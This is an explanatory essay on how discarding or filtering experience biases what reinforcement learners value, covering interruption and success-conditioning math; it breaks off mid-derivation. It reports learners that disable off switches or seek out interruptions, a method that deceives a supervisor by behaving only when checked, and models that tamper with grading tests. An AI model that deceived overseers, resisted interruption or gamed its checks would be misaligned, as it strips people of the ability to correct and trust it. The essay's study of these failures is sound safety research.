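# How discarding or filtering experience biases what reinforcement learners come to value

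## How a learner gets its values from experience, and where filtering enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program (the learner, or agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Programs trained this way have outplayed people at Atari games, and the same approach now trains language models to work through mathematics and code. What a program learns depends on which experience is used to update it, and engineers seldom use all of it. They skip tasks, stop long attempts, throw out failures and clean up transcripts. Some of these filters are harmless, but others leave the learner with wrong predictions or unintended habits.

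### A corridor with one reward

A small example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is enough to define all the terms. The world is a vertical corridor of three cells, labeled S1 to S3 from top to bottom, with an exit beyond each end. In every cell the learner can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0, including leaving by the top exit.

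Each cell is a state, and "up" and "down" are the actions. One run from start to exit is a trajectory, or episode: the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards the later they come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run straight down from S1 has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A run that doubles back once between S3 and S2 takes two more steps and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A run that leaves by the top gets 0.

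A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the learner picks actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return that a given policy earns from that state, so it always depends on the policy. S1 is worth 0.81 under a policy of always moving down, but only 0.17 under a policy of tossing a coin at every step, because many runs then leave through the top.

The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). For the coin-tosser in S3, moving down is worth 1, moving up is worth 0.34, and the cell as a whole is worth 0.67, so the two advantages are +0.33 and −0.33. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The learner starts without these numbers and has to estimate them from its runs. Its value estimates are predictions of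 the return.

### Four ways of learning from runs

The simplest method is to average. In Monte Carlo learning, the learner waits for a run to finish and then moves its estimate for each state it visited some way toward the return that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [G − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If η is one over the number of visits, the estimate is the mean of the returns seen so far. Three runs from S1 with returns of 0.81, 0.66 and 0 give an estimate of 0.49. This is fair for the policy that produced the runs, provided the runs are complete and reach the learner in the proportions in which the policy generates them. The run that left by the top has a return of 0, but it must still be included when taking the mean.

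Waiting for the end of every run is slow, and whole returns are noisy. Bootstrapping replaces the rewards not yet seen with the learner's own estimate for the next state. Two classic algorithms do this for action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, Sarsa applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next. Q-learning substitutes the best available action, whatever the learner goes on to do:

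Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the learner moves down from S2 into S3, where its current estimates are 1 for "down" and 0.81 for "up", and then moves up to explore. Sarsa pulls the estimate for "down in S2" toward 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, while Q-learning pulls it toward 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy that is acting, including its exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns about the best policy while a different one, the behaviour policy, produces the data.

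As Murphy notes, Q-learning can learn from transitions recorded by older versions of the policy, or from the logs of a system that never learned at all. When the learner keeps its estimates in a table, they converge on the right values if every action in every state keeps recurring, the learning rate decays properly, and the rewards and next states recorded for each action occur in the proportions in which the environment produces them. The last condition is easy to overlook because the environment normally satisfies it. It can hold no matter who chose the action, but it can fail if some of the action's outcomes are left out of the data.

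The freedom also shrinks when a neural network or other approximation replaces the table, because adjusting the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others. In a standard counterexample that Murphy reproduces, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, which the approximation can represent exactly. The behaviour policy takes one action six times in seven, while the policy under evaluation always takes the other. Bootstrapped updates on that data make the parameters grow without bound.

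*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where the on-policy/off-policy difference affects safety. A learner crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point per step, and its route passes through a cell where the environment halts it half the time. A longer route includes a button that disables the halting. Drawing on earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong, the paper reports that if an interruption overrides the learner's action, Q-learning learns neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions, because what it learns does not depend on the behaviour policy. Sarsa and policy gradients lack this property, though a simple modification sometimes provides it. Leike and colleagues see the core of the problem as the difference between the data the learner saw and the data it would have seen without the interruption. Filtering creates the same kind of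 difference in a learner's data.

Policy gradients drop the detour through action values and adjust the policy directly. Leaving out a discounting term, the basic update (the REINFORCE algorithm) is

θ ← θ + η Σₜ [Gₜ − b(sₜ)] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, Gₜ for the return from step t onward, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) for the direction in which to change θ so that the action taken becomes more likely. The reference reward b is the baseline. An action that did better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely. Because the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to one, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update where it was and only reduces the noise. A common choice is the estimated value of the state, in which case the bracket is an estimate of the advantage. All of this is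 a statement about averages over runs drawn from the current policy. Runs from an older policy, or a batch with some of the current runs missing, need not have the same average.

For language models, the baseline often comes from other attempts at the same problem. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

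In the last method, an engineer collects trajectories, keeps some of them, typically the successes, and trains the policy to imitate the actions in those. This is usually called *success conditioning*, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes it as training sequence models on filtered trajectories. The update contains no return, baseline or penalty. Reward affects training only through the choice of which trajectories to keep, so the filter is the learning signal. The method treats every action in a kept trajectory as worth copying, including lucky and irrelevant ones, and it can copy only what the behaviour policy did.

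### Two senses of "value"

In everyday speech, what someone values shows in what they choose. In reinforcement learning, "value" usually means predicted return, which doesn't always determine what a learner chooses, even in the corridor. If γ is 1, delay doesn't reduce the return, so the best achievable return from S2 is 1 whether the learner moves down at once or goes up to S1 first and comes back. Two learners with the same, perfectly correct value estimates could therefore behave differently.

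Some learners are trained without such numbers. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that REINFORCE learns from the returns of complete trajectories without a value function. Language models are trained both ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, which estimates values, alongside the policy, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. A model trained with GRPO may still develop a strong disposition to check its work, write long answers, or tamper with the tests that grade it. The network might also form something like a value estimate internally, but the training doesn't depend on it. Below, "learned tendency" means what a trained policy is disposed to do, and "value estimate" means the number.

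Filtering can distort either a value estimate or a tendency, but we measure the distortion differently. The correct value estimate is the true average return, so we can say whether a filter made the estimate too high or too low. For a tendency, we have to compare the result with what training on all the data would have produced, or with what the designers wanted, and these can differ.

### Where experience goes missing

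A language model learning to program, for example, is trained in a loop. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, a checker scores them, the scores are converted into advantages, and an update changes the policy that will write the next batch. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generating the attempts took roughly 70 to over 90 percent of the time of a training step, so there is a strong incentive to generate less.

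Filtering first enters when engineers choose training problems, before the model has written anything. If a model solves a problem nine times in ten and makes eight attempts per group, it will get all eight right or all eight wrong in about 43 percent of groups. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from those groups, though they use as much compute as the others. Engineers therefore try to drop problems that are too easy or too hard. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a filter that used recorded attempts by another model, CodeLlama-Instruct, to remove coding problems that model always passed or always failed, and kept 11,937 from one collection. The weakness of this approach is that the success rate depends on both the problem and the policy, as Gholipour and colleagues stress, and changes as the policy learns. Experience can also go uncollected without any action by engineers, because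 a policy that has stopped trying an action produces no further evidence about it.

A length limit may cut off an attempt before it finishes. Limits help because a few very long attempts can hold up a whole batch, and early in training most of that length is wasted. The DeepScaleR project began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), then raised it to 16,000 and 24,000. It reported using about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout.

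An attempt can be finished and scored but still left out of the update. PODS, one method in the survey, generates a large batch, trains on the subset whose rewards vary most, and reaches its peak accuracy at least 1.7 times sooner. *GRPODropout* (2026) deletes some of the attempts with positive advantage to keep the policy from narrowing too early to a few ways of answering. A filter can also remove only part of an attempt. Penalizing a failed attempt also penalizes its useful steps, so *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) examines an optional filter that, in failed attempts only, keeps just the tokens at which the model was most undecided. Safety is another reason to delete attempts. A developer who catches an attempt passing the tests by rewriting them may well prefer that the model not learn from it.

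Attempts that pass the filter may still be weighted unequally in training. To keep the hardware busy, many systems let generation run ahead of training, so the data comes from a slightly older policy. The usual correction is an importance weight, the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Extreme weights make training unstable, so engineers clip them or reject the samples that carry them.

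Many learners also store experience in a replay buffer and draw on it repeatedly, which gets more use out of each transition and breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps. But buffers have limited space and old data grows stale, so some of it has to be discarded. One replay method for language models drops attempts more than ten training steps old. Other buffers keep everything for a while but draw the transitions with the largest prediction errors more often, so the learner trains less on the rest.

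The last place filtering enters is editing. Before fine-tuning a model on transcripts, a developer may cut the passage in which an earlier model lied or cheated and keep the rest, again for safety. The learner then trains on a sequence of actions that perhaps no policy ever produced.

### What the keep rule depends on

Most of the evidence for such filters is that accuracy held up or rose on the tasks the developers tested. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish that finding from a guarantee that the updates still serve the original objective, and from the weaker guarantee that they correctly serve an objective the filter has changed. Knowing that a filter saves money or steadies training doesn't show which guarantee, if either, holds.

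A filter's keep rule decides which experience is used for learning, and it is useful to know what information that rule depends on. It may depend on nothing, as when a program discards a random tenth of all runs. It may depend on the state and the action at the time of choice, as when a program drops every step recorded in S3 or every problem about geometry. Or it may depend on what happened afterwards, as when an engineer keeps only the runs that left by the bottom exit. Selection bias, the error that arises when the kept data differ systematically from all the data, takes a different form in each case, and sometimes there is none.

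A length limit is not neutral even though it is the same for every attempt, because which attempts exceed it depends on what happens during them. Two filters with the same purpose can also differ in whether they depend on the outcomes the learner is about to learn from. Skipping a problem because the model solved it every time last week uses old outcomes, so the decision is fixed before the new attempts begin. Generating eight new attempts and discarding them because all eight succeeded bases the decision on the new outcomes.

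## Deleting whole episodes

Suppose a person supervises a robot while it learns and stops it whenever it gets into trouble. Deleting the stopped runs and training on the rest can teach the robot to seek out the situations in which the person had to step in. The runs may seem worth deleting because the robot never finished them and a human caused part of what happened. Whether deleting them has this effect depends on how they differ from the other runs, which we can make precise with a little algebra.

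### What deletion does to an average

Let w be the probability that the keep rule retains a given trajectory. If the rule involves no chance, w is simply 1 or 0. Each trajectory then turns up in the surviving data in proportion to its original probability times w, so the average return among the survivors is

E[G | kept] = E[Gw] / E[w]

where E stands for an average over all the trajectories the policy produces, and E[w] is the fraction that survives. The covariance of G and w measures whether the two rise and fall together, and equals E[Gw] − E[G]E[w]. Substituting it in gives

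E[G | kept] = E[G] + Cov(G, w) / E[w]

The last term is the bias. It is positive if the rule tends to keep runs with high returns, negative if it tends to keep runs with low ones, and zero if w is uncorrelated with return. Discarding a random tenth of all runs gives every run the same w of 0.9, so the covariance is zero and the only effect is a smaller sample. When the covariance isn't zero, collecting more runs doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. Since the covariance is divided by E[w], a given covariance produces a larger bias when a smaller fraction of runs is kept.

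Starting from S1, the coin-tossing learner in the corridor leaves by the bottom in a quarter of its runs, and its average return is 0.17. If a faulty sensor at the top exit loses half of the runs that leave there, the surviving fraction is 0.625, the covariance is about 0.064, and the bias is about 0.10, so the estimate for S1 is 0.27. If the sensor loses all of those runs, the estimate is 0.68.

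The same formula holds for an action value, provided the averages cover only runs in which the learner took that action in that state. Deletion can change the learner's behaviour only if it biases the estimates for different actions by different amounts, because raising every estimate equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

It is also possible to bias a state's value while leaving its action values alone. Start the coin-tosser in S3 and delete half of the runs whose first move is up. Moving down is still worth 1 and moving up is still worth 0.34, but "down" now makes up two thirds of the first moves, so the average return from the start of a run rises from 0.67 to 0.78. (Deletion can also shift the baseline in a policy gradient, so policy gradients need separate treatment.)

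### What deletion does to the apparent world

For a learner that bootstraps from single transitions, the relevant formula is Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | s, a, kept) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(kept | s, a, s′) / P(kept | s, a)

The denominator is the average chance of survival over the possible next states, and it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Next states that tend to lead to deletion look rarer than they are, and the rest look more common. The same formula applies to rewards. Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited data will then converge on values that are correct for the altered probabilities and rewards rather than the real ones.

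If survival depends only on the current state and action, the numerator and denominator cancel and the transition probabilities don't change. A rule about whole episodes rarely has this property at every step. Under the rule "delete the run if the robot enters the storeroom", whether the run is deleted no longer depends on what comes next once the robot is in the storeroom, but one step earlier it depended entirely on what came next. Deleting the whole episode removes the transition into the storeroom, along with everything before it.

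This distortion does not occur in the corridor, because each move has only one possible outcome and no filter can change its probability. Even if the sensor at the top loses every run that exits there, Q-learning on the remaining transitions still learns the correct value of 0.81 for moving down from S1. It has no record of moving up from S1, so its estimate for that move stays at its initial value. A Monte Carlo learner given the same data overestimates the value of S1 under the coin-tossing policy by a factor of four.

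When chance plays a part, the distortion also depends on the policy, because what the learner does after reaching s′ affects the probability that the episode is kept. The world as it appears in the kept episodes can therefore change as the learner improves, even though the real world and the keep rule stay the same.

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) measures this distortion directly in learners that replay some stored experiences more often than others. For each state and action, it compares how often each outcome occurs in the store with how often the learner draws it for training. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences, so zero means no distortion.

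### A learner that comes to choose the interruption

The best-known warning about deleting interrupted runs is a footnote in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where Orseau and Armstrong note that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. They refer the reader to an example from a short forum post by Stuart Armstrong himself. GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum, lists a copy under his name from May 2017.

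The learner first chooses between two actions, a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a junction, where chance sends the run to either a safe state or a dangerous one. Overall, a is worth γ/3, so b is the better choice. Suppose a human interrupts every run that reaches the dangerous state, and an engineer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, the junction always leads to the safe state. The junction's estimated value rises to 2/3, and a's rises to 2γ/3, which is more than the γ/2 for b. The learner therefore switches to a and risks reaching the dangerous state.

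These values follow if the junction leads with equal probability to the safe state, worth 2/3, or the dangerous state, worth 0. The covariance between return and survival is 1/6, and half of the runs through the junction survive, so the bias is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, which raises the junction's value from 1/3 to 2/3. The transition formula gives the same result because the apparent probability of reaching the safe state is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.

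The preference also flips if the human intervenes often enough, even if not always. Armstrong points out that the interruption probability can be a constant somewhat below 1, so that every state still appears infinitely often in the surviving data. In the even-chance version, an interruption probability of c makes the junction's estimate 2/(3(2 − c)). The learner gets 0.5 by choosing b, so its preference flips once c passes two thirds. The junction's estimate is 0.44 at c = 0.5 and 0.61 at c = 0.9.

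Nothing in the data then corrects the mistake. As the learner takes action a more often, it reaches the dangerous state more often, so the human interrupts more often and the engineer deletes more runs. The learner's values are now wrong in both senses of the word, because its estimate for a is twice what it should be and it now tends to choose a.

If the deletion probabilities are known, weighting each surviving run by one over its chance of survival can in principle undo the bias. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) does this with estimated dropout probabilities. But the correction fails if the human always interrupts in the dangerous state, because no run through that state survives.

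### Interruptions without deletion

Orseau and Armstrong were after something more ambitious than an unbiased average: a learner that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions, however often they happen.

Leaving interrupted runs in the data isn't enough to prevent bias. In one example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, for a reward of 0. If these shutdowns are logged as ordinary events, carrying is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

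Deleting the rainy runs would work here because the rain has nothing to do with how much a trip would otherwise have earned. Every remaining trip earns 1, which is what a trip earns when nobody interferes. In Armstrong's example, by contrast, the human steps in at exactly the state from which the run was going to earn less. An engineer who knows only that a human interrupted some runs can't tell which situation applies.

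Orseau and Armstrong instead change what an interruption is. They treat it as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, so it is no longer an event in the robot's environment. If the robot's own (base) policy is π, the policy that actually runs is

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) indicates whether state s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy the human imposes (for example, backing away from a cliff), and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. The log then consists of ordinary transitions, but someone other than the agent chose some of the actions.

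Roughly, a learner is *safely interruptible* if, as θ rises toward 1, its own policy still becomes optimal assuming no further interruptions. Under this definition, interruptions can affect learning along the way, as long as the effect vanishes in the long run.

Q-learning qualifies because its update doesn't depend on who chose the action. Interruptions change how often each state and action appears in the data, but not what happens after them. In the full log from Armstrong's example, the junction leads to danger half the time, so Q-learning correctly gives b the higher value.

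The guarantee holds only if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, so the interruptions can't become near-certain too quickly. In one schedule that works, the exploration rate and the chance of escaping an interruption both shrink in proportion to 1/log t.

Sarsa doesn't qualify, because the next action in its update may be one that the human imposed. The proof uses two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the learner can get a reward of 0.9 and stay put, or get 1 and move to the second state. There it can get 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action with no reward. Without interruptions, always going for the 1 is worth 2 and always staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, always going for the 1 is worth at most 1.75, so staying put becomes the better choice. Sarsa can therefore settle on a policy that is worth 0.2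 less than the best one once the interruptions stop. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change. It samples the next action for the update from the learner's own policy, even if the human imposed a different one.

Monte Carlo learners are harder to correct. They learn from the whole return, which depends on every later action, so they must reweight each run by how likely its actions were under the base policy relative to the policy actually followed. Armstrong proved in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that this can fail even if every possible run keeps recurring. In the proof, one choice gives a reward of −1 and the other −3, and the base policy picks each half the time, so the correct value is −2. During run n, an interruption forces the −3 choice with probability 1 − 1/(n log n). Runs in which the learner escapes the interruption and gets −1 are rare, but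 each has a weight of n log n, which is enough to outweigh all earlier runs, so the estimate never converges. The estimate does converge if the chance of escape at each state falls only as fast as 1/log n.

Leike and colleagues tested the contrast between methods with neural networks, in their grid with the halting cell and the button. They trained A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, and Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicts. (The team discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs per method before averaging, which is itself a filter that raises the reported returns.)

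The result depended on which move the log recorded. When the halting mechanism overrode a move, Rainbow had to update on the move that took place, "up", rather than the one it had proposed, "left", and the team had to change their code to do this. If the log recorded the proposed move, "left" would seem to fail about half the time in that cell, and Rainbow would again learn as if the interruption were part of the environment.

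The same experiment deletes episodes, but only for scoring. To measure safety, the team counted reward only from uninterrupted episodes, and they warned that using this score as a training objective could introduce a bias. The covariance formula suggests that a learner trained on the score could raise it by steering episodes that were going badly into the halting cell, so that they would no longer count.

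### Deleting steps instead of episodes

Discarding interrupted data can help when several learners share an environment and interrupting one affects what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car has an incentive to drive too close, because then Adam never slows it down.

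Ordinary Q-learning doesn't solve this for *independent learners*, each of which records only its own action. Suppose two learners each pick 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. The second favours 1 but explores 20 percent of the time, picking at random when it does. If the first plays 0, they match in 10 percent of rounds. If an interruption then forces the second learner to play 1 in nine rounds out of ten, the match rate for 0 drops to 1 percent. The first learner doesn't record the second's actions, so it can't account for this change, and its estimate for 0 drops too. What it learns therefore depends on how the second learner's actions were chosen.

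The remedy is to drop every step at which anyone was under interruption. In the remaining rounds the second learner is following its own policy, and the match rate is 10 percent again. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this pruning makes each remaining step teach a learner the same thing it would have taught without interruptions, under these conditions:

- After every step, each learner receives a signal that shows whether anyone was under interruption during it.
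- The update rule is "neutral", meaning that it makes no direct use of the interruption probability and that, once the state, everyone's actions and the current estimates are fixed, the recorded experience doesn't depend on that probability either. Q-learning qualifies. Standard Sarsa doesn't, because it records a next action that may have been forced.
- Every action in every state keeps recurring, which again limits how fast interruptions can become certain.

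In the model of interruption, a learner reads the state of the stop button before it acts, so whether an interruption occurs can't depend on how the step turns out. The argument depends mostly on this additional condition, which in symbols is P(interrupted | s, a, s′, r) = P(interrupted | s, a). Substituting it into the transition formula gives a ratio of 1.

This is consistent with Armstrong's example, which El Mhamdi and colleagues themselves cite. They show in their appendix that if pruning depends on where a step leads, that destination looks rarer than it is. Deleting whole episodes has this effect because it removes the step out of the junction only when that step leads to danger. If the engineer had removed only what happened inside the dangerous state, the step into it would have remained in the data at its true frequency of one half.

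Removing only those steps would still not be enough if the human interrupted every time, because no step out of the dangerous state would remain and its estimated value would stay at the initial guess. With γ = 0.9, an initial guess of 0.5 gives the junction an estimated value of 0.56, and the learner again prefers a. The condition that every action keeps recurring rules this case out.

The theorem covers rules that learn from one transition at a time. It doesn't directly apply to a Monte Carlo learner, because the return from an earlier step still includes rewards from during and after the interruption. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learners end up behaving well. Interruptions still affect how often each state and action appears, and if the learners could settle into any of several stable arrangements, interruptions can push them toward one. El Mhamdi and colleagues also expect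 that a neural network might overfit the states into which interruptions push it.

### When someone overrides the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy methods does not correctly separate those that ignore interruptions from those that respond to them. Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy methods ignore interruptions and on-policy methods respond. Langlois and Everitt define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary environment plus a function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. The function can represent a human override, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act.

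Several standard definitions of a good policy agree in an ordinary environment but differ once something modifies the learner's actions. Q-learning's equations don't contain P_A, so it converges on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Sarsa's result depends on which next action it uses in its update. "Virtual Sarsa" draws that action from the learner's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and converges on the same policy as Q-learning even though it is on-policy. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was executed. It accounts for overrides in later states but not for an override of the action it is currently choosing, and in some environments it has no stable solution to converge on. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward, treat an override like any other obstacle to reward.

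To tell these apart, the paper uses a task with a flawed reward. The learner chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and a random flip sends it to the other place 10 percent of the time. Doing the job properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the learner goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort, which carries a penalty of 3. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average returns below follow from the rewards and the flip rate, and the last two columns come from small grids based on those of Leike and colleagues. In the whisky grid, drinking gives a small bonus but makes the learner's later moves mostly random.

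| Method | Policy in the supervised task | Average return | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both places | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both places | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, behaves in simulation, exploits in reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

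Evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly triggered the abort. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are still preferable, because their failure makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The whisky column shows that a method that ignores human overrides also ignores damage it does to its own ability to act. No method in the table gets both grids right, but a designer can get both right with Q-learning by changing which action is logged. Logging the executed action makes Q-learning ignore the override, whereas logging the action the learner intended makes the override part of how the environment responds, so Q-learning learns to leave the whisky alone. This works only when the override depends on what the policy would do in the current state. In the simulation task, the supervisor checks what the policy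 would do in a different state, and relabelling actions cannot turn that into an ordinary transition.

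## Learning only from successful or high-scoring attempts

Policies usually improve when they are trained only on their own successes, even though this discards every failed episode. Training by imitation copies how often each action appears in the kept runs. Actions that lead to success make up a larger share of those runs than of the original data, so the policy shifts toward them. By the covariance formula, the same filter should be about the worst one for estimating values, because a value estimate averages the returns of the kept runs, and those are all high.

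Researchers arrived at success conditioning from two directions. One was work on control tasks. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) trained a policy to imitate good and bad runs alike, with each run's return as an extra input, and then set that input to a high return. The Decision Transformer (2021) applied the same idea to fixed datasets, using the architecture used in language models, and *RvS* (2021) put many such methods in a common framework. If runs can only succeed or fail, setting the input to success is equivalent to deleting the failures and imitating the rest.

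Language-model developers explicitly discard failed attempts. STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on whichever of its own worked solutions reached the right answer, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists ReST and ReST-EM as later methods of the same type. Rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning is now a standard stage in training language models. In *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, each round adds newly verified runs to the training set and restarts training from the same base model. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the last round.

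### What imitating successes does to a policy

Suppose every run ends in success, with a return of 1, or failure, with a return of 0. Then V(s) is the probability of succeeding from state s under the old policy π₀, and Q(s, a) is that probability after taking action a. The new policy π₊ picks actions as the old one did in the runs that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

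An action becomes more likely if its success rate is above the state's average, and less likely if it is below. The learner never computes Q or V, because counting the actions in the kept runs has the same effect.

Suppose a run in the corridor succeeds if it leaves by the bottom exit, however long it takes. The coin-tosser succeeds from S1, S2 and S3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Moving down from S3 always succeeds, so a policy trained only on the successful runs moves down there with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or 2/3. The probability of moving down is 3/4 in S2 and 1 in S1, because no run that moved up from S1 succeeded. The new policy therefore never leaves by the top, and one round of training raises the success rate for runs starting in S1 from 25 percent to 100 percent.

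But the new policy still takes five moves on average to get from S1 to the exit when three would be enough, because a run that took extra moves before leaving by the bottom counts as much as one that went straight there. Further rounds won't fix this, because every action the policy now takes eventually leads to success, so there are no failures to delete.

### Why exact imitation can't make the policy worse

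Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* works out what optimization problem this procedure solves. The central quantity is the *action-influence* of a state, which measures how much the policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success:

I(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) [A(s, a) / V(s)]²

A(s, a) is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The influence is zero if the policy always takes the same action, or if all the actions it takes succeed equally often. In the corridor, the influence is 1 in S1, 0.25 in S2 and 0.11 in S3.

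To measure how far the policy moves, Russo uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) [π₊(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1]²

The Bayes formula makes the term in brackets equal to A(s, a) / V(s), so the divergence equals the influence. The gain equals it as well. If A(s, π₊) is the average advantage of the actions that the new policy picks, then at every state

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

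This is the action-influence identity. Because a sum of squares can't be negative, following π₊ for one step and then returning to π₀ is never worse than following π₀ throughout. The same is true in the next state, so the learner can also take its second action from π₊, then its third, and so on until every action comes from π₊, without the success rate ever falling. Russo shows that the relative improvement from each state is at least I(s). For S1, this guarantees that the success rate at least doubles, and it actually quadruples.

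The proof holds even if outcomes are partly random, but it assumes that "success" is what the developers want and that the learner reproduces π₊ exactly, as if it had unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The identity also connects the procedure to *trust-region* methods such as TRPO and its descendant PPO, which maximize an estimate of improvement while limiting how far the policy can move. The estimate is

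L(π) = Σₛ d(s) A(s, π)

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the old policy. Let d₊(s) be the expected number of visits in successful runs only. Then π₊ is the policy that maximizes L(π) subject to

Σₛ d₊(s) χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) I(s)

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the gain that any policy can make within the limit, and π₊ reaches that bound. The data determines this limit, whereas in TRPO an engineer chooses it.

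The chi-squared limit restricts movement toward rare actions more tightly because the divergence divides by the old probability. With a fixed limit, an action of probability δ can rise only to the order of √δ, compared with 1/log(1/δ) under the Kullback–Leibler divergence that some other methods use. For a one-in-a-million action, ignoring constants, these are 0.001 and 0.07. The chi-squared limit does allow the new policy to drop actions that the old one took, which TRPO penalizes.

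### When one round achieves almost nothing

Russo shows how much this caution can slow learning, using a choice between two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds in half its runs, and the better arm accounts for 50.5 percent of those successes. One round of imitating them raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the way to the 0.505 that always pulling the better arm would give.

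Each further round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the policy needs roughly 110 rounds to pick it 90 percent of the time. If the arms paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, one round would be enough.

A high success rate also slows learning. Q(s, a) can't exceed 1, so an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V(s). If a policy already succeeds half the time, the probability of a rare but excellent action can at most double.

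Developers can detect a wasted round without running the new policy. They can compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, using both policies' action probabilities in the successful runs they already have. If the divergence is close to zero, the first-order improvement is too.

Repeating the procedure adds a risk, because nothing in it forces the policy to explore. With finite data, an action's probability can fall to zero by chance, and it then stays at zero. If a policy takes an action of average quality 1 percent of the time, a batch of 50 successful choices will not include it about 60 percent of the time. Russo left the convergence of repeated rounds as an open question, which *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) has since examined.

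### The first step is a policy gradient

Although success conditioning doesn't look like a policy gradient, its first step is the same as a step of REINFORCE, apart from its size. Let ρ be the policy's overall success rate and ℓ the imitation loss, which is the average of −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over successful runs. Restricting an average to successes is the same as weighting each run by R/ρ, where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At the point where π is still π₀, this gives

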